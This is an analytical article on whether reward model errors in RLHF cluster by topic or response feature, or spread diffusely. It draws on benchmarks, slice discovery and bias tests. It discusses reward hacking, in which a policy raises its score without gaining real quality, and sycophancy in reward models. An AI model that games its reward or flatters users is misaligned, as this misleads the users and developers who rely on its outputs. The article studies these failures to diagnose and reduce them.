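# Are reward model errors localized in semantic regions or spread diffusely?

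## Reward models, their errors, and what "localized" would mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. To train a chatbot, developers first fit a reward model to judgements, by people or by another AI system, about which of two answers is better. Then they adjust the chatbot's language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

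Reward models sometimes score the worse of two answers higher. These errors might fall into groups that can be named, such as questions about medicine or answers that agree with the user, or they might be scattered across everything the model scores, with nothing in common. A developer who can name the group can collect data for it, correct for it or watch it during training. If the errors are scattered, only broader remedies are left, such as cleaning the labels or optimizing less strongly for the score. "Localized" has more than one meaning, though, and some of the best-known errors are localized in one sense but not in another.

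### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred response is often not correct. Both may be wrong, in which case the label records only that one was less wrong. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$.

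The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison, connects that number to the labels. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels probable by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

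The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change this probability, because $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a constant per prompt. If a poem scores 4 and a proof written for a different prompt scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which is better. An error in a reward model is therefore a pair of responses to the same prompt that the model ranks in the wrong order.

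Sometimes no set of scores can match all of people's preferences. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and any reward model must then get at least one of the three pairs wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this can happen when a different attribute decides each comparison. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the data break the Bradley–Terry assumption, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences. Closeness here is a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the dataset compares them. Rare kinds of comparison contribute little to this average, so a model can make errors on a neglected topic with almost no increase in training loss.

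### How a policy turns errors into behaviour

During reinforcement learning the policy $\pi$ does not simply maximize the score. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

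The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly drift from the reference policy is penalized. For a given prompt, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$. The arbitrary constant per prompt multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. But if the reward model overrates one response by one unit relative to the alternatives, that response's odds rise by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the effect of a flawed reward grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

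A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. With n = 1, the reward model's errors have no effect on the output, but as n grows, it becomes more likely that at least one response scores high by mistake.

Either method can end in reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to improve it. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of its training task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

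The survey also argues that hacking is the inevitable result of compressing rich human values into a single number, and that in large models it is no longer a collection of local bugs. This is a hypothesis about why errors exist, and it doesn't specify where they occur. A compressed score could lose information mostly on one subject, or mostly about one property of the text. The damage also depends on error coherence, which is how much errors on different prompts push the policy in the same direction.

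### When annotators disagree

Researchers usually count reward model errors against human labels, but human annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind two preference datasets whose published versions included only aggregated labels. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair, the figure was 24%.

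In samples of the contested pairs, differing taste in verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Hallucinations and other mistakes in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%, and prompts with two sensible readings accounted for about a fifth in each. Most of this disagreement does not come from carelessness. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task itself calls on annotators' own beliefs and experience.

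Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the two responses about as sharply on contested pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. One strong open model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the response it preferred an average win probability of 0.84 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model's error on a tie is in how strongly it prefers one response. A count of misordered pairs misses this error, because it is hard to call either order wrong when the responses are tied.

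Some labels really are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable label errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. The last two figures may overstate annotator error, because the method labels single responses. Where a dataset records only which of two responses won, labeling each response separately discards the comparison and brings back the lack of a common scale across prompts, which could account for some of the flags. Pan, Yang and colleagues also expect noise to vary from example to example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

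Uneven noise can manufacture a pattern. Suppose a reward model truly misorders a share $e$ of pairs, and a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong independently of that. The measured error rate is then

$$e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho.$$

A reward model with a true error rate of $e = 10\%$ on every topic will show 14% errors on arithmetic if 5% of the arithmetic labels are wrong, and 34% on poetry if 30% of the poetry labels are wrong. A benchmark would show a weakness in poetry, even though the difference comes entirely from the labels. If the label error rate $\rho$ were the same on every topic, the bad labels would instead raise every topic's measured error rate and look like diffuse failure. For example, a perfect reward model would score 80% on every topic if 20% of the labels were wrong.

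An "error" has to mean a pair that the model ranks differently from a stated reference, whether that is a majority vote, an expert's judgment or a checkable answer. Pairs that annotators disagree on are best counted separately. Collecting more pairwise votes does not fully solve the problem of disagreement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that, when annotators differ in type, comparisons of two responses cannot reveal the mix of types; that requires rankings of three or more responses.

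### Three patterns in 10,000 pairs

People who ask whether reward model errors are localized may have any of three patterns in mind. An error is topic-bound if it concentrates on prompts of one subject or kind, such as tax law or requests for poems. A feature bias is an undue preference for some property of the response, such as its length or a flattering tone, and it can occur on prompts about any subject. Residual error is the error that known topics and features don't explain.

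Length bias, the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher, is localized or diffuse depending on what "localized" means. It is highly localized in the sense that one short rule describes it, but it misorders pairs about cooking, contract law and Python alike, so a map of errors by subject would not reveal it.

Suppose a reward model misorders 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs in a test set, an error rate of 25%, and the better response is the shorter one in 2,500 of the pairs. In case A, length plays no part in the errors, and a single topic with 1,000 pairs contains 800 of them. The other 9,000 pairs contain the remaining 1,700, an error rate of 18.9%. In case B, the error rate is 25% in every topic and in every group produced by splitting the pairs on any feature. In case C, the model always scores the longer response higher, so it is wrong on exactly the 2,500 pairs where the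 shorter one is better. Those pairs make up a quarter of each topic.

| Case | Worst topic | All other topics | Better response is longer (7,500 pairs) | Better response is shorter (2,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: topic-bound | 80% | 18.9% | 25% | 25% |
| B: residual | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| C: feature bias | 25% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures are identical for B and C, so clustering the prompts by subject gives a 25% error rate in every cluster in both cases. The errors are diffuse in B, but in C a single rule accounts for all of them, which becomes visible only when the data are split by length. A uniform error rate across topics is therefore evidence only against errors tied to topic.

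A topic can have a high error rate and still account for a minority of the errors. In Case A, the bad topic has an 80% error rate but holds only 800 of the 2,500 errors, so 68% of the errors lie elsewhere. If a developer collected enough new data to bring the topic down to the error rate of the other topics, that would remove about 611 errors and lower the overall rate from 25% to 18.9%.

The length split in case C sorts pairs by whether the *better* response is shorter, which one can know only from the label. In case A, a developer can see that a prompt belongs to the bad topic and distrust the score before anyone has judged the responses. In case C, the developer can't tell from the prompt whether to distrust the score. Even a developer who sees both responses knows only that the model will favour the longer one and that this will be wrong a quarter of the time. The developer can instead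 correct the score by removing its dependence on length. The two kinds of localization need different repairs, and a repair for one may do nothing for the other.

Real reward models will mix all three patterns, and a feature bias need not apply to every comparison. A model might favour the longer response only when the two are otherwise close, or only in some subjects, which would make the bias partly topic-bound.

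### Error slices, and groups that only look like one

Machine-learning researchers have a name for the groups at issue. A slice is a describable subset of the data, and slice discovery is the automatic search for slices where a model does badly. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, but the definitions carry over. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem this way: given a model $f$ with loss $\ell$, find a rule $S$ that marks each example as in or out, such that

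$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid S=1\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] + \epsilon,$$

with the marked examples as coherent as possible. The risk in the slice must exceed the risk in the whole population by a margin $\epsilon$. The rule may use the label $Y$ as well as the input $X$, which is what lets the length split in case C qualify. If the loss counts 1 for each misordered pair, the bad topic of case A passes for any margin below 0.55. In case B no describable slice passes.

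The definition has to require coherence. Otherwise any model's errors would count as localized, because the set of all its errors has a 100% error rate. But coherence is hard to measure. Yu and colleagues measure it by proximity in an embedding space, where texts or images with similar content lie near one another. They link each example to its nearest neighbours and call a slice compact if its members link mostly to one another. A topic will usually be compact in this sense, but the 2,500 misordered pairs of case C would be scattered across the space unless the embedding happened to encode which response is longer.

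*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses a different standard, grouping errors that are "wrong for the same reason". For each test example, the method estimates how removing each training example individually would change the test example's loss. It then clusters test examples with similar patterns of estimated changes. For a simple linear classifier, this groups examples that have similar internal representations and are wrong in a similar direction.

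The same calculation for a Bradley–Terry model gives a suggestive result. Write the reward as $w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the network's representation of prompt and response. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is then

$$-(1-p)\,\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct order. Setting aside a rescaling step, two errors fall into one group when their *difference* vectors point the same way. Much of what the two responses share, subject included, drops out in the subtraction. What remains is how the better response differs from the worse, and in case C that always includes being shorter. Clustering of this kind could thus find a length bias that clustering by topic cannot. How cleanly the subtraction works in a real network is an empirical matter.

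Even a sound measure of coherence can count one fault as many. The evaluation in *CB-SLICE* (2026), a recent method for images, rewards slices whose members all come from a single known failure, even if several small slices divide that failure among them. Applied to case C, it would reward one slice for short answers about cooking and another for short answers about law. A developer reading the list would see a dozen local problems instead of one general problem.

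Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the output of slice discovery algorithms. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two such algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results. As a baseline, they drew random samples of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, 20 images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the students described the group of images on which they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then gathered images matching each description and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

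Of the 136 hypotheses that could be checked, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline of random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant, so at least one of the tools helps. But nearly two thirds of the patterns that people saw in a small random sample of errors were not real weaknesses by this test.

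For the two algorithms, a slice's apparent coherence, measured by how many of its 20 images fitted a participant's description, had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. Three people described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

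Johnson and colleagues suggest a reason, which the invented example illustrates. Suppose 1,000 of the pairs in case B concern cooking. The model misorders 250 of them, the same share as elsewhere. An algorithm designed to find groups of similar pairs with a high error rate can return 20 of those 250. All 20 are about cooking and misordered, so a reader would conclude that the model fails on cooking. The display leaves out the 750 cooking pairs that the model ordered correctly.

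Chance also makes some clusters look worse than they are. If we split the 10,000 pairs of case B into 100 clusters of 100 and the errors fall at random, the average cluster has 25 errors, but the worst will typically have around 36. On fresh data, that cluster's error rate will drop back to about 25%. A search over many clusters therefore needs either a wider margin than this or a second sample to confirm what it finds.

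The remedy for both problems is to state the hypothesis in words and then measure the error rate on every example that fits it, whether the model got that example right or wrong, preferably in data not used in the search. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this, in which a language model reads the whole dataset and marks the examples that match a description. The paper also examines how practitioners slice data without such a tool. In the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations, the most common ways were by the text's subject domain (65 uses) and its length (61), and nearly all the others likewise came from existing annotations or a few lines of code. Properties that take judgement to recognize, such as a translation being too literal, were largely missing.

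Some slices are also much harder to find than others, even with human help. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) measured how many human annotations a classifier needs to recognize a given slice of online comments. Comments about an identity, such as "female" or "christian", took a few hundred. For slices that depend on how readers reacted, such as "disagree" or "sad", the classifier had in some cases hardly improved before 1,000. Comments about an identity are probably easier to recognize because they share vocabulary. This biases the evidence toward errors tied to a topic, which such a search will find more readily than errors that depend on manner or tone. Errors that the search leaves ungrouped may still cluster by topics or features that nobody has tried.

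## Benchmark scores broken down by task and by kind of edit

Sorting test items by task and comparing scores is the most direct way to look for topic-bound errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 100 reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the good response highest. Random scores would pass 25% of these items.

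### Scores on six kinds of task

Precise Instruction Following adds a checkable constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u. In Factuality, the bad responses contain hallucinations or other basic mistakes, and in Math they reach a wrong answer. In Safety, the good response declines a request and the three bad ones comply. In Focus, the bad responses answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model scores higher on it for rating every right answer above every wrong one, by a gap wider than the spread among the right answers.

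The table gives percentage scores from mid-2025. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, led the ranking with an average of 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge. QRM-Gemma-2 is a larger but older reward model.

| Subset | Prompts | Source of the bad responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
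| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | ordinary model output | 66.3 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Math | 183 | ordinary model output | 77.6 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Factuality | 475 | ordinary output and errors made on request | 84.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Safety | 450 | ordinary output and output made on request | 96.7 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | answers to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | written for the test | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.2 |

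A model fails an item when at least one of the three bad responses outscores the good one, so each failed item contains one to three misordered pairs. The leading model's 33.7% failure rate on Precise Instruction Following therefore means that it misordered between 11.2% and 33.7% of pairs.

Excluding Ties, which isn't scored by plain accuracy, the leading model failed about 191 of 1,763 prompts. Precise Instruction Following has 9% of the prompts but 28% of the failures (54). Factuality has more failures (73), but its failure rate is less than half as high. These two subsets and Math together contain 46% of the prompts and 88% of the failures. Errors are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, although no single subset contains most of them.

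### A fault in the model or a harder task

A low subset score may only mean that the items are hard. If difficulty were the whole explanation, every model would score low on the same subsets. All 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list score lowest on Precise Instruction Following (35.0% to 66.3%), which is consistent with this explanation. The Math results are not, because Math is the second-lowest score for Skywork-Reward-V2 and the highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

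The researchers also trained their own reward models, varying the preference data and the starting language model. With the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting point, switching from one preference dataset to another raised Focus from 71.3% to 93.7% but lowered Factuality from 74.3% to 62.9%. Training on both datasets kept most of the benefit of each (88.9% and 73.3%). Math scores depended more on the starting model. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, reached 71.6%, while one built on a Llama model ten times larger reached 69.9%. These weaknesses come from the choice of training data and starting model, so a developer can shift them by changing either.

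Scores on Precise Instruction Following varied little across 18 combinations of starting model and data, staying between 31.9% and 45.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter models did no better than the small ones. Disputed labels can't explain these scores, because a short program checks each constraint. Either the task is hard for reward models in general or all these training recipes have the same gap. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family, scored 66.3%, which suggests a gap in training.

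Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven other tests, and the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result. The breakdown by task has some practical value, because scores on the Math subset predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Benchmark scores were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning results. A reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark left the policy at 54.5 on a set of downstream tasks, barely above its starting point of 54.1, while one that scored only 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The higher-scoring reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy did. The pattern of errors on a fixed audit distribution may therefore be a poor guide to the errors that a policy meets in training.

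A breakdown by task also can't reveal every bias that cuts across tasks. On 977 prompts, reward models ranked text from their own base model, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias appeared with every preference dataset the researchers used.

### Natural mistakes and mistakes made to order

Some of the bad answers in the Factuality subset contain mistakes that language models made while trying to answer normally. Others come from models that the researchers had instructed to insert subtle factual errors. When Malik and colleagues built versions of the subset from each source, reward models did worst on the version with only natural mistakes. The published version mixes both kinds, partly because natural mistakes alone yielded too few items.

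Many tests of reward models use inserted errors, which are easier to detect than the mistakes a policy makes by itself. A researcher damages a good answer in a known way and checks whether the score falls. This isolates the cause, but a model that passes may still miss the policy's own mistakes, which are the ones that matter in training. Inserted errors may be easier to detect because they clash with the sentences around them, whereas a natural error usually comes with reasoning that supports it. This explanation is plausible, but Malik and colleagues did not test it.

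The real gap could be wider than the benchmark indicates. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Subtle mistakes are probably over-represented among the discarded items, because they are more likely to make two strong models disagree.

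In the table, the leading model scores lowest where the bad answers are all ordinary output, higher where the sources are mixed, and highest in Focus, where the bad answers are most artificial. This pattern is only suggestive, because the subsets also differ in task and Gemini 2.5 Pro does not follow it. But some of the apparent difference between topics may come from how the researchers made the wrong answers.

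### Surface cues in the benchmark

Good and bad answers may also differ in ways unrelated to quality. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such differences automatically. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The tool then tests every pattern on the data and keeps those that occur with one label significantly more often than chance in both a discovery sample and a held-out sample.

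It found 195 significant patterns in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, 163 in Focus, 61 in Safety, 4 in Math and 3 in Factuality. None of the 95 candidates in Precise Instruction Following was significant. Sample size doesn't explain these differences, since Factuality is nearly as large as Focus. Excluding Ties, dedicated reward models score highest on the subsets rich in surface cues.

In Focus, the strongest cue is length. Responses of more than 300 words were bad 82% of the time, and their odds of being bad were 6.4 times higher than those of shorter responses. These figures imply that a response of 300 words or fewer was the good one about 58% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is the opposite of the familiar bias towards long answers, so a reward model with that bias would score lower on Focus than it would if it judged relevance alone.

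In Safety, the good response is always the one that declines, so the good responses contain apologies and the word "cannot". Ravuru and Srivastava treat this result of the design as a spurious correlation. A reward model that always scored refusals above other responses, even for harmless requests, would pass nearly every item, so the high Safety scores don't show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just favors refusals.

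None of this shows that any reward model uses these cues, because the researchers searched only the benchmark's text. In their experiments on text classifiers, they also edited patterns out of the text and checked whether the predictions changed. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, even the pattern with the strongest association (an odds ratio of 10) had no reliable effect on either of two classifiers. None of the 13 patterns tested on movie reviews had a reliable effect either. The paper's statement that the tool "recovers known reward-model biases" therefore goes further than its evidence, which shows only that the benchmark contains cues a reward model could use. The absence of patterns in Precise Instruction Following is also weak evidence, because the subset is small and cues of tone or topic are hard to write as a line of code.

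### Ten edits and 26 reward models

Finding out what a particular reward model depends on requires changing the text and scoring it again. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten edits meant to preserve the substance. Five alter the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typos. The other five alter the responses by lengthening them, adding Markdown formatting, swapping in synonyms, translating them, or both translating and formatting them.

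For each preference pair $i$, the method compares the model's confidence in the correct order before and after the edit:

$$\Delta_i = \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big) - \sigma\big(r(x'_i,y'_{c,i}) - r(x'_i,y'_{r,i})\big),$$

where primes mark the edited text. The effect size is the mean of these drops divided by their standard deviation. If the edit had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise of the same size, so flipping the signs of the $\Delta_i$ at random should make no difference. The test flips them $B$ times and counts the number of times $c$ that the flipped data give a test statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. Since ten tests per model would produce some false alarms, a further correction limits their expected share.

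Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on the chat, math, code and safety portions of RM-Bench. In chat, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models and synonyms that of 20, whereas lengthening did so for only 4 and odd punctuation for 3. The researchers call the vulnerability patterns "highly idiosyncratic", which fits the other edits better than translation and synonyms, since those two affected most of the models. Skywork-Reward-V2, the leader on RewardBench 2, was less confident when responses were translated (an effect size of 0.55) and more confident when they were lengthened or formatted with Markdown.

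The researchers then examined which edits tend to affect the same models. In math and code, the edits fell into two distinct clusters. One contains changes of wording, such as synonyms and translation, and the other contains formatting, length and all the noise added to prompts. A reward model that is sensitive to one edit in a cluster tends to be sensitive to the others, so the ten edits may reflect only two underlying weaknesses. In chat, the correlations were all positive but formed no clear groups, and the results for safety fell in between.

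The clusters group edits, so they are evidence about feature biases and not about which prompts reward models get wrong. The loose structure in chat does not make the errors there residual, because each weakness is still tied to an identifiable kind of edit. But a developer who fixed one weakness in chat could expect less benefit for the others. The clusters are also based on just 26 models, several from the same families, and in math and code most of the effects used to compute the correlations were small.

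Reward models were most stable under edits in math and code and least stable in chat and safety, although the leading models on RewardBench 2 are mostly far more accurate on Safety than on Math. Reliance on surface cues may explain this. If a reward model recognizes a good refusal by its stock phrases, translation and synonyms would remove those phrases. Nobody has tested this directly.

A reward model can lose confidence without changing which response scores higher, so many of these vulnerabilities are not errors in the sense of misordered pairs, but they may still matter. For ten of the reward models, Zang and colleagues trained one policy on clean data and another on data containing the edits, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the policy trained on data containing the edits did (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy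 under the edits was a poor predictor of this (−0.26, not significant). However, some loss of confidence is justified if synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core" of a response, as Zang and colleagues say they do.

### Scoring a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a much cruder edit by deleting the question when testing four reward models trained to judge step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. This changed the scores less than removing half of the solution, replacing the question with a different one, or altering the question's numbers did.

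Hiding the question from the reward model also had a small effect on best-of-n sampling. Without selection, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% on four mathematics tests. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with a small Skywork reward model raised this to 66.5%, or 66.1% with the question hidden, so most of the gain remained, though it was small to begin with. In a setting with more room for improvement, choosing the best of 8 solutions raised a weaker policy from 24.8% to 35.2%. With the question hidden, it reached 32.2%, about 70% of the gain. When the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions, the result fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection.

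Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the problem. The wrong-question result complicates this, because a model that ignored the question would not be affected by a wrong one. A written solution usually restates the quantities it uses, so a reader could often reconstruct the problem from the steps. The most likely error is then accepting a coherent solution to a misread problem, which a breakdown by mathematical topic would not isolate. This weakness may be specific to reward models of this type, because the best general-purpose reward models reject nearly all the bad responses in Focus, which are also coherent answers to the wrong question.

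## Controlled tests of length, hedging, position, sycophancy and style

The preference for long responses was one of the first reward model biases that researchers measured closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets of general questions, technical questions and dialogues. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.55 to 0.72. The researchers then trained policies against these reward models and compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Factors other than length accounted for only 2% of the rise in reward on general questions, where the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 53% on technical questions and 27% on dialogues. The researchers also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding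 it only for approaching a target length. On general questions, simulated judges preferred its answers to those of the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with a reward model.

Singhal and colleagues also looked at which training pairs the reward models misordered. On most pairs, the models gave the two responses nearly equal scores. When a model was confidently wrong, it had almost always scored the longer response higher. A single rule, that the model prefers the longer response, therefore describes nearly all the confident errors, much as in case C of the invented example, but it explains little about the many pairs with nearly equal scores.

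*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In each prompt, a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction that gave no reasons 95% of the time. This figure probably reflects a preference for fuller answers as well as for agreement. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces most sycophancy to earlier stages of training, so a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't prove that its reward model is at fault.

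Separating agreement from fullness, or length from quality, requires a counterfactual pair, in which only one property changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports five tests on five reward models. Four of the tests use controlled edits like these, and the fifth uses correlations. Three of the models, including the RewardBench 2 leader Skywork-Llama-8B, belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies one training pipeline to different starting models. The fourth model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from Malik and colleagues, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

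Most of the tests use multiple-choice questions from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks). The length results below come from GSM8K alone, while the hedging and agreement figures cover all four datasets.

| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one (%) | Same, with the correct solution padded (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with a user's wrong answer (%) | Average style correlation |
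|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 0.11 |

### A length bias that changes sign

For the length test, a Llama model attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words), then had the same model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether it sees the original or the expanded version.

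DeBERTa picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time at normal length, which is no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was padded. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that it can judge mathematics. The four newer models chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 points. The developers of these newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

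The reversal doesn't hold for all longer responses. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 ordinary responses to the same general instruction, all three Skywork models still scored longer ones slightly higher (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13), and only AllenAI-Llama-8B scored them slightly lower (−0.06). Zang and colleagues had also found that lengthening responses made the leading Skywork model more confident. The newer models seem to penalize padding added to an already complete solution, rather than length itself. The rewriting model may also have added mistakes or muddled the reasoning, in which case some of the lower scores would be deserved.

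### Hedged answers and the order of options

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so the hedge usually affected its preference more than correctness did.

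A reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. Skywork-Llama-8B did so in only 0.7% of cases on GSM8K and 2.4% on MMLU. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in 5.6% of cases on GSM8K but 62.6% on PlausibleQA. Its bias against hedging is strong in mathematics but absent, or even reversed, on factual questions whose wrong answers look believable. A bias about a feature such as hedging can therefore also depend on topic.

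The problem extends beyond short quiz answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of responses about law, policy and compliance. In each pair, one response was a rewrite of the other that had one flaw but nearly the same length. When the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats, the models preferred the original in 21% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model, and two of the eight did worse than chance.

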